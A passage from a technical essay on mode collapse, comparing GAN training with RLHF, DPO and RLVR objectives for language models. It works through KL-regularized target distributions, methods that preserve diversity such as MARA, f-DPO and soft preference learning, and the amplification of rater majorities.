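which is the gradient of the log-likelihood of real data, and so of forward KL with the sign reversed.

Goodfellow's second argument was about model capacity. A single Gaussian fitted by reverse KL to a distribution with two modes covers only one of them, but a mixture of two Gaussians would cover both and bring the reverse KL to zero. Reverse KL therefore favours covering as many modes as the model can represent. GANs often produce fewer than that, so Goodfellow concluded that the cause was a defect in the training procedure.

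The capacity argument is sound, but the f-GAN evidence is weaker than it looks. Goodfellow gives no count of modes, and the recipe above only reweights images the generator already makes. Suppose half of the real images show dogs, but the generator produces only one dog in every 1,000 images. Each generated dog image gets a weight of 500, but a batch of 64 images has only a 6% chance of including one. Ordinary maximum likelihood training samples from the data, so a batch of the same size would include about 32 dogs. Goodfellow points out the related weakness that a handful of samples dominate the gradient.

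Later experiments suggest that the training objective does matter when real data supply the samples. Grover and colleagues trained a normalizing flow both adversarially and by maximum likelihood, which is forward KL with real images as the samples. The flow gave real photographs far more probability after maximum likelihood training. However, the two runs also differed in whether training used an exact density or a critic's estimate, so the gap can't all be attributed to the divergence.

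### The distribution that training aims for

Preference fine-tuning is easier to analyse, because its ideal outcome has a formula. Write R(y) for the reward of answer y and leave out the prompt. The RLHF objective is

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − R(y)/β]

Now define the target distribution

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting G into the objective gives

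J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G)

Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL between the policy and G. This is a different KL from the one in the penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model. If the network can represent G and training succeeds completely, the policy ends up equal to G, so reverse KL alone doesn't lose any of G's variety.

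Whether G has much variety to begin with is the subject of GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their analysis rests on the odds between two answers. Z cancels, leaving

log[G(y_1)/G(y_2)] = log[π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)] + (R(y_1) − R(y_2))/β

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the second term is 100, so the target makes the better answer e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that judges prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. The target therefore almost never produces the other answer, even though judges are almost evenly split. At β = 0.1, the better answer would be only 2.7 times as likely.

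The second case is an exact tie in reward, which is normal in RLVR because every correct answer scores 1. The reward term is then zero, so the two answers keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 4%, and wrong answers the remaining 56%. With a very small β, the target gives the two correct answers about 91% and 9% of the time. The rarer answer's probability more than doubles, but it is still only a tenth as likely as the other.

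GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. Their title is too strong for this case, because a policy that matched the target would have the same imbalance between correct answers as the reference model.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer comes out ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good modes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely when β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.132. The formula gives these odds at other values:

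| β | Odds of the higher-reward mode against the lower-reward mode |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion |

In training runs with a small policy over 100 possible tokens, the preferred mode did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The odds between the two modes stay within 3 to 1 in either direction only for β between about 0.083 and 0.31. When a prompt has many good answers, each pair balances at a different β, so usually no single β balances them all.

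Some developers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across more answers. If the bonus has weight η, the target becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(R(y)/(β+η)). This flattens the reference model's distribution and weakens the effect of reward. When η equals β, the ten-to-one imbalance between the two correct answers shrinks to about three to one.

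### Why a forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL training

A natural response is to reverse the penalty and maximize

J_fwd(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The forward-KL penalty grows large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model gives. But switching to this penalty doesn't turn training as a whole into forward-KL minimization, because the reward is still averaged over the policy's own answers.

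The derivatives make this clear. Fitting a policy to a fixed target h by forward KL pushes the probability of y upwards with a force of h(y)/π(y). The corresponding force from J_fwd is R(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y). Up to a constant c, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, the two agree only if

h(y) = (R(y) + c)π(y) + βπ_ref(y)

The supposed target contains the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does, except in the trivial case where all rewards are equal.

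True forward-KL training towards G would mean supervised learning on answers drawn from G, but nobody can sample from G directly. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods such as STaR and RAFT approximate this training. Those methods sample many answers, keep the ones with high rewards and train on them by maximum likelihood.

The reversed penalty does have an optimum of its own. If the reference model gives some probability to a highest-reward answer, the optimum is

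G_fwd(y) = βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. For unequal rewards, the two penalties can give very different targets. Suppose that only two answers exist, the reference model gives each half of the time, and their rewards differ by 0.1. The odds in favour of the better answer are then:

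| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 200 |

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and much less on the type of KL. At β = 0.1 that is clearly right. At β = 0.001 both targets are lopsided, but the second answer would still appear about five times in 1,000 samples under the forward penalty, and in practice never under the reverse penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their work, describes the regularizer's role more carefully, saying that it affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

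### Changing the rewards

If the target is the problem, developers can change the rewards to get a better target. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It picks a threshold for a good answer and leaves every reward below the threshold alone. Among the good answers in a batch, it chooses as its anchor z the one that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

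R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The added term cancels the differences between the reference model's probabilities for good answers, so with this reward the formula for G gives each good answer the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β). In the example with correct answers at 40% and 4%, the rarer one gets a bonus of β log 10, which is 0.23 when β = 0.1.

The bonus can be much larger for long answers. If the reference model gives one good answer a log-probability 100 nats below the anchor's, the bonus is 10 at β = 0.1, while the highest ordinary reward may be only 1. The method also treats each exact wording as a separate answer, so a target that gives every good string equal weight would favour whichever idea can be worded in the most ways.

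In the simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They ran ordinary training with a range of β values and random seeds. In most runs the model learned the format, but in all except one it ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. With MARA, the model gave the two numbers almost equally often in many runs, with no loss of correctness.

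The shape of the target can't explain the collapse in the ordinary runs. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target keeps them in the reference model's proportions, and a policy that outputs only 1 doesn't match it. The more likely cause is the learning process, in which an answer that becomes more probable early on is then sampled and reinforced more often. MARA probably helped by offsetting the higher probability that the reference model gave to 1. This experiment supports MARA as a remedy, but it weakens the claim that the objective is designed to collapse.

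A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests, using a reward model to score its answers, and tested the trained model on prompts that call for creative answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that compare several sampled answers to the same prompt. The held-out reward comes from a different reward model, and the distinct-answers column estimates how many different ideas appeared in ten samples.

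| Training | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with a forward-KL penalty had the highest reward and the largest number of distinct answers. The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward and 0.25 for distinct answers, so most of the smaller differences could be noise. Ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little collapse to repair. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, decreased with every method.

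In a third test, on language models that design drug molecules, MARA generally matched or slightly beat an established method. On one task, it found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the established method. The two methods scored similarly on most measures of broad structural variety, but MARA did worse on one of them in that task. This fits MARA's design, which evens out probabilities without any information about which answers resemble each other.

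### Changing the divergence in DPO

The case for changing the divergence itself goes back to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, which extends DPO to a family called f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function f, and the family includes both directions of KL as well as Jensen–Shannon. Write u for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. In ordinary DPO the implicit reward is β log u plus a constant. In f-DPO it is βf′(u) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f, and the loss for a pair becomes

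−log σ(βf′(u_w) − βf′(u_l))

f′(u) is log u + 1 for reverse KL, which gives the DPO loss, and −1/u for forward KL. The constant cancels only for some divergences. Wang and colleagues prove, as their main technical result, that it cancels for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon.

They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences and sampled 25 answers to each test prompt. Accuracy measures agreement with the preferences in the dataset, and random guessing would score 50%. Self-BLEU measures how much the answers overlap in wording, so a lower figure means more variety.

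| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

The α-divergences lie between reverse and forward KL. As the divergence moved towards forward KL, variety rose but accuracy fell almost to chance. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, both changes were very small.

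These results show that the divergence in the DPO loss matters, but part of the effect may come from how much each divergence changes the model at the same β. Suppose judges prefer one answer in a pair 75% of the time, and the policy fits this only by making the other answer rarer. The difference in implicit reward must then reach log 3. With β = 0.1, the policy has to make the dispreferred answer 59,049 times less likely than before under reverse KL, but only 12 times less likely under forward KL. A model that changes less will keep more of its variety and learn fewer of the preferences. A fairer test would adjust β for each divergence until the accuracies matched, and then compare variety.

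Wang and colleagues also tried these divergences with PPO. Putting a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty into the reward made training unstable, because those penalties vary over a much wider range than the reverse-KL one. They got better results when they made the penalty a separate term in the loss.

### Matching a distribution over sampled answers

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for forward KL in reinforcement learning. It argues that GRPO collapses because it implicitly minimizes reverse KL, and it proposes distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which approximates minimizing forward KL.

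DMPO samples a group of answers from the policy and builds two distributions over them. The first is a target that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward and α is a temperature. The second gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(φ), where φ is the policy's average log-probability per token for that answer. DMPO adds the squared difference between the two distributions to the ordinary GRPO loss.

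Li and colleagues tested it on ten hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid solutions but few good ones. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Quality ratio, text problems | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Quality ratio, visual problems | 38.4% | 43.1% |
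| Average accuracy, six mathematics tests | 42.5% | 44.5% |

The performance gains are real, but they are weak evidence about forward KL. Li and colleagues replaced forward KL with squared error because forward KL's gradient can explode when the policy gives an answer almost no probability. That same gradient would force a policy to recover a lost mode. All the answers come from the current policy, so the matching term has no effect on solutions that the policy has stopped producing. Using the matching term without GRPO gave a quality ratio of 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

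The matching term also changes the target. Because φ is an average per token, two answers of n tokens match the target only when their total log-probabilities differ by n(r_1 − r_2)/α. With α = 1 and answers of 400 tokens, a reward gap of 0.1 requires a difference of 40 nats, which is as steep as a KL-regularized target at β = 0.0025. But answers with equal reward and length should end up with equal probabilities, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. DMPO resembles MARA in this respect, and GX-Chen and colleagues would expect it to help for the same reason.

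It is also unclear whether DMPO produced more variety. Li and colleagues report that it had lower entropy than GRPO, which they interpret as confident reasoning. DMPO's answers stayed at about 400 tokens while GRPO's shrank to fewer than 200, so longer reasoning could account for some of the improvement. Counting the distinct good solutions to each problem would have tested the claim about collapse more directly than the quality ratio does.

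### A comparison that favoured reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They set out to fix a flaw in GRPO, which usually penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference model, although an early token also affects how far all later tokens will depart. Their method, FRPO, also penalizes each token for the departures that follow it.

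One experiment compared both directions of KL divergence within FRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, which should favour a model that tries varied approaches.

| Test | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.82% | 75.62% |
| AIME24 | 32.23% | 22.32% |
| AIME25 | 11.76% | 18.94% |
| AMC23 | 79.16% | 70.55% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.57% | 53.05% |
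| MinervaMath | 48.02% | 46.37% |

Reverse KL did best on five of the six tests. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. Their explanation is plausible because variety among wrong answers doesn't help pass@16.

The ranking is not very stable, though. When they subtracted a baseline from the penalty to reduce its one-sided push, reverse KL dropped from 84.82% to 68.27% on MATH500 and fell behind forward KL. On AIME25, reverse KL went from behind forward KL to well ahead of it. Changing this one detail of the estimator moved some scores more than changing the direction of KL did. The experiment also used only the smallest of their three models.

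### Where the samples come from

The disagreements look smaller once we separate which distributions each method compares from where it gets its samples.

| Work | Distributions compared | Source of samples | Result of moving towards forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-GAN, as reported by Goodfellow | Real data and generator | The generator, for its own updates | Still few modes |
| Wang and colleagues | Policy and reference model | Fixed preference pairs | More variety, lower accuracy |
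| Li and colleagues | Reward-based target and policy, within a group | Current policy | Better solutions, lower entropy |
| Yao and colleagues | Policy and reference model | Current policy | Lower pass@16 on five of six tests |

The usual argument for wide coverage depends on minimizing forward KL to the target G using samples from G, and none of these methods does that. When the samples come from the current policy, a forward-KL term has the same weakness as in a GAN. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 20% of the time and the policy's rate has fallen to 0.1%. Sixteen samples from the policy will miss that answer 98% of the time, compared with 3% for sixteen samples from the reference model. In theory, reweighting the policy's samples corrects for this on average, but in practice most batches contain no sign that anything is missing.

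A developer who wants a forward-KL penalty to protect variety should therefore compute it on answers from the reference model. The penalty would still protect only the variety that the reference model has, including its bad answers.

### When the model can't represent the target

So far, the argument has assumed that the policy can match its target. If it can't, the direction of KL matters again, as it did when a single Gaussian was fitted to two humps. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this case for RLVR.

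When answers are either right or wrong, as β shrinks the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Without a KL penalty, a policy that repeats one correct answer scores as well as the filtered model. The penalty favors the filtered model because it is closer to the reference model than any other distribution that is always correct.

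For a reference model that is right 10% of the time, Dymetman's formula gives a target that is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. Reducing β further, to 0.001, therefore adds almost nothing to the target's accuracy.

When a policy can't reach the target, lowering β can greatly reduce the diversity of its outputs. The objective scores each policy by its accuracy minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so as β falls, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs the difference in KL. One of Dymetman's examples has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs in almost the same proportions as the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the time. These figures imply that the objective favours the second policy when β is below about 0.064.

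A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, because that is a single sequence of tokens. Covering all the correct answers in the right proportions is harder, because the model has to coordinate its choices of token throughout each answer. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard language model can exactly represent the filtered model.

He illustrates the effect with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possibilities. The policy chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't enforce the rule directly. It can, however, learn to repeat the same token throughout. Exact optimization gave these results:

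| β | Probability of the commonest sequence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. Dymetman also fitted the same restricted policy to the filtered model by minimizing forward KL. The resulting policy was much closer to the filtered model, with a forward KL of about 1.0 compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But only 39% of its sequences were correct, up from 35% for the reference model. When the policy can't represent the target, training with reverse KL makes it repeat one correct answer, while training with forward KL makes it produce varied answers that are mostly wrong. Wang and colleagues lost accuracy when they moved to forward KL, which may partly reflect the same trade-off.

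A real language model can condition on everything it has written, so this restriction is far more severe than any it faces. Limited capacity certainly can't explain collapse on the "1 or 2" task, because any language model can give two tokens comparable probabilities. Dymetman also tested a version of the toy policy that conditioned on both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly. When β was small, gradient ascent from the reference model still made this policy collapse, because the steep early gains in accuracy pulled it towards a few sequences. The calculation covered all 27 sequences exactly, which rules out sampling error. Goodfellow's diagnosis of GANs therefore fits this case too, because the training procedure lost variety that the target had and the model could represent.

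## When the preferences themselves favour few answers

Preference tuning can reduce a language model's variety even when optimization succeeds. The optimal model may give one answer 98% of the time when only 60% of raters prefer it. Better optimization makes this worse because it brings the model closer to that lopsided target. GANs had no equivalent of this cause of lost variety, since a GAN at its optimum produces each kind of image as often as that kind appears in the real data.

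### From a small majority to near certainty

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that has learned this preference exactly satisfies σ(r_A − r_B) = p, so the gap in reward is the log-odds of the raters' choice:

r_A − r_B = log(p/(1 − p))

The RLHF target multiplies the reference model's odds by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), which gives

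π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With a 60% majority, the raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1 the policy's odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98.3% of the time. The same formula gives these shares for other majorities:

| Raters who prefer A | Policy gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
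|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for both RLHF and DPO, extends it to more than two answers, and notes that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about reducing income inequality, on which a survey splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the formula gives the leading option a probability of 99.996%. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because a more precise estimate of the same split leads to the same policy.

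The KL penalty, which Slocum and colleagues blame for this, is more accurately described as too weak. Without the penalty, the policy would give A every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. With a penalty weight of β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy would give A exactly as often as raters prefer it. Developers want a small β so that the reward can override the reference model's tendencies, but a small β also removes most of the penalty's effect in keeping answers varied.

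### Weighting variety separately

The KL penalty has two parts: the policy's entropy, H(π), and the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's answers. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight, in a method they call soft preference learning (SPL). It maximizes

E_π[r(y)] + αH(π) + βE_π[log π_ref(y)]

Setting α = β recovers standard RLHF, and a larger α adds an entropy bonus of weight α − β, which flattens the target odds to

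π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))^(β/α) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 leaves the raters' odds unchanged, so a 60% majority stays at 60% if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With β = 0.1, ten-to-one odds in the reference model shrink to 1.26 to 1.

Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO version of the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using Anthropic's HH preferences. They fixed β at 0.1, varied α from 0.1 to 1.1, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. In all nine plots, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even. In six of them, it also beat several refinements of temperature sampling. Quality fell at high values of α, and the best results came from values between 0.1 and 1, so the setting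 that should reproduce the raters' proportions was not the best in practice.

Variety also matters when a model can attempt a problem many times. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, where 40% of the preferred solutions use coordinates. At β = 0.1, the policy would use coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts, so the chance of using them at least once in 16 attempts would be only 24%. A policy that kept the 40% share would almost certainly use them at least once.

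Their mathematics experiments partly support this. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions per problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL's chance of finding at least one correct solution was 10% higher than DPO's, and SPL needed only 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. Extra variety does little harm on an easy problem, since a model that is right 40% of the time instead of 50% will still almost certainly succeed at least once in 128 attempts. On a hard problem, raising the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success from 47% to 72%.

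SPL also made the model's confidence more accurate on multiple-choice questions. DPO had made the model more overconfident, and raising α soon reversed this without reducing the accuracy of its answers.

### Bias inherited from the reference model

The calculation for the 60% majority assumed a neutral reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine what happens without that assumption. If β = 1, which is harmless in the neutral case, and the reference model favours B by 99 to 1, the target gives A only 1.5% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, and prove that other f-divergences don't remove it. They describe it as the loss of minority opinions, but in this example the majority's answer nearly disappears, because the reference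 model strongly favoured the other one.

When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this imbalance, since a longer answer is usually far less probable as an exact string.

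They then asked which regularizer would make the policy match the reward model's preferences, with each answer's probability proportional to e^r. Let R(π) be a bonus that depends only on an answer's own probability. At the maximum of Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))], every answer must satisfy

r + R(π) + πR′(π) = constant

A matching policy has r = log π + constant, and R + πR′ is the derivative of πR. Integrating therefore gives

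R(π) = −log π + C_1 + C_2/π

The terms with C_1 and C_2 add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they don't change which policy is optimal. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy, with a weight of 1. This is the same objective as SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.

Since β is 0, this objective contains no information about what normal text looks like. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Even if a million of them were good answers, their reward would have to be about 200 higher than that of the rest for the target to produce a good answer half the time. The OPT model that Xiao and colleagues trained this way produced unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

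They fixed this with a conditional version. It uses the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a cutoff, and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. To evaluate it, they took pairs of answers and measured the KL divergence between the policy's preference and the reward model's. The new method reduced this matching divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The OPT figures come from runs with β = 0.1, in which they multiplied the learned reward by ten. At β = 1, the case their theory covers, the OPT results were as follows:

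| Method | Matching divergence | Perplexity | Entropy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 1.17 | 6.64 | 1.84 | 89 |
| Conditional, cutoff 0.5 | 0.89 | 6.78 | 1.57 | 241 |
| Conditional, cutoff 0.3 | 0.97 | 7.94 | 1.20 | 257 |
| Conditional, cutoff 0.1 | 1.10 | 20.82 | 0.60 | 256 |

All three conditional runs matched the reward model better than standard RLHF did. They also had lower entropy, although the method is meant to preserve variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrated on answers above the cutoff. Answers also became almost three times as long. The matching measure compares exact strings, so it is sensitive to length, and part of the better match may have little to do with representing more opinions.

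Another proposal is to replace the reward with a game. In Nash learning from human feedback, the policy is trained to give answers that raters would prefer to those of the strongest possible opponent. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the solution is to always give that answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. The game produces a mixture only when there is no overall winner, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Changing the game's payoffs can't fix this in general. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences guarantees a unique solution that matches the raters' proportions.

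Even a policy that matched its raters would reflect the make-up of the rater pool. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that when training data is pooled, each group has influence in proportion to its share of the comparisons. It proposes optimizing rewards separately for different kinds of preference.

### Raters favour familiar text

So far the judgements themselves have been taken at face value. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to believe statements that are easy to process. Zhang and colleagues model the bias by adding a term to the reward:

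r(y) = r_true(y) + w log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and w is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the RLHF target gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the reward now raises their reference probabilities to a power above 1 instead of preserving their relative odds. This favours the answers that were already most common.

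To measure w, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used logistic regression to estimate how well the difference in log-probability predicted which answer people found more helpful. The estimates of w were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. With the Llama model, moving from one standard deviation below the mean difference to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 percentage points, from about 41% to 59%.

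Two correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clumsy one is less helpful and less probable, so a reasonable dislike of bad writing may explain some of this effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and the judgements in one of the datasets came from GPT-4.

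Putting the estimated w into the formula may also overstate the effect, because the regression used averages per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With w = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. Three equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would then appear about 97%, 3% and 0.2% of the time. If the bias depends on the average per token, the exponent for answers of n tokens is 1 + w/(nβ), which is only 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens. The most common joke would then rise from 50% to 51%. The experiment is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to cause collapse in long answers.

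Results from Tulu 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, also suggest that typicality bias is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked the 70B model to continue poems and scored the semantic diversity of the results. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before any preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning has no inherent bias towards collapse and can raise or lower diversity towards its target, depending on the model and dataset. Tulu's large drop during supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect the examples used.

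Models now make many of the judgements people once made, which could create a feedback loop. Preference training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model favour predictable writing more strongly when judging, each generation of judges would narrow the next generation of policies. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made the model's own writing more predictable but hardly changed its preferences as a judge.

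### What a different prompt can recover

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, but that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is varied. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, the average over ten trials was close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct requests for a state mostly produced California and Texas.

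On creative writing, the method raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct prompting. For the Tulu model after DPO, it preserved 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
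|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for several answers produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When models could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.4% of the possibilities with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Zhang and colleagues add that verbalized sampling uses more tokens than a single answer and can lower quality in weaker models.

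Still, the recovery shows that preference fine-tuning had not erased the missing answers. The policy could produce them but rarely did when asked for one answer. Users of a standard GAN can't recover missing outputs by changing a prompt, because its generator takes only random noise as input.

### When sharpening is useful

Amplifying the majority is often right. If a question has one correct answer and 60% of raters recognize it, a policy that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that copies the raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the HH dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. When disagreement is random error, sharpening works like a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and want preference matching only for prompts whose answers depend on opinion or taste.

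This defence applies to factual questions, arithmetic and other tasks where raters disagree mainly because some of them are wrong. Even there, it holds only if the majority is right. By the same calculation, if 60% of raters share a misconception, the policy repeats it 98% of the time. The defence is weaker for hard problems that allow many attempts, where a less popular approach may be the one that works. It doesn't apply to creative writing, simulated survey respondents or the generation of varied training data, where users need a range of outputs.

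On questions of opinion, matching the spread of human views may not be the best goal. A model that matched the income-inequality survey would recommend lower taxes on the wealthy to one user in ten, but each user would still see only one view. A single answer that explained all four options might serve everyone better, and if raters preferred that answer, sharpening would make it more common.

A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which case applies. A 60–40 split looks the same whether raters hold two firm opinions or are all unsure about one fact. Asking the same raters again would help, because people with firm opinions would mostly repeat their choices.

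### What a GAN remedy would match

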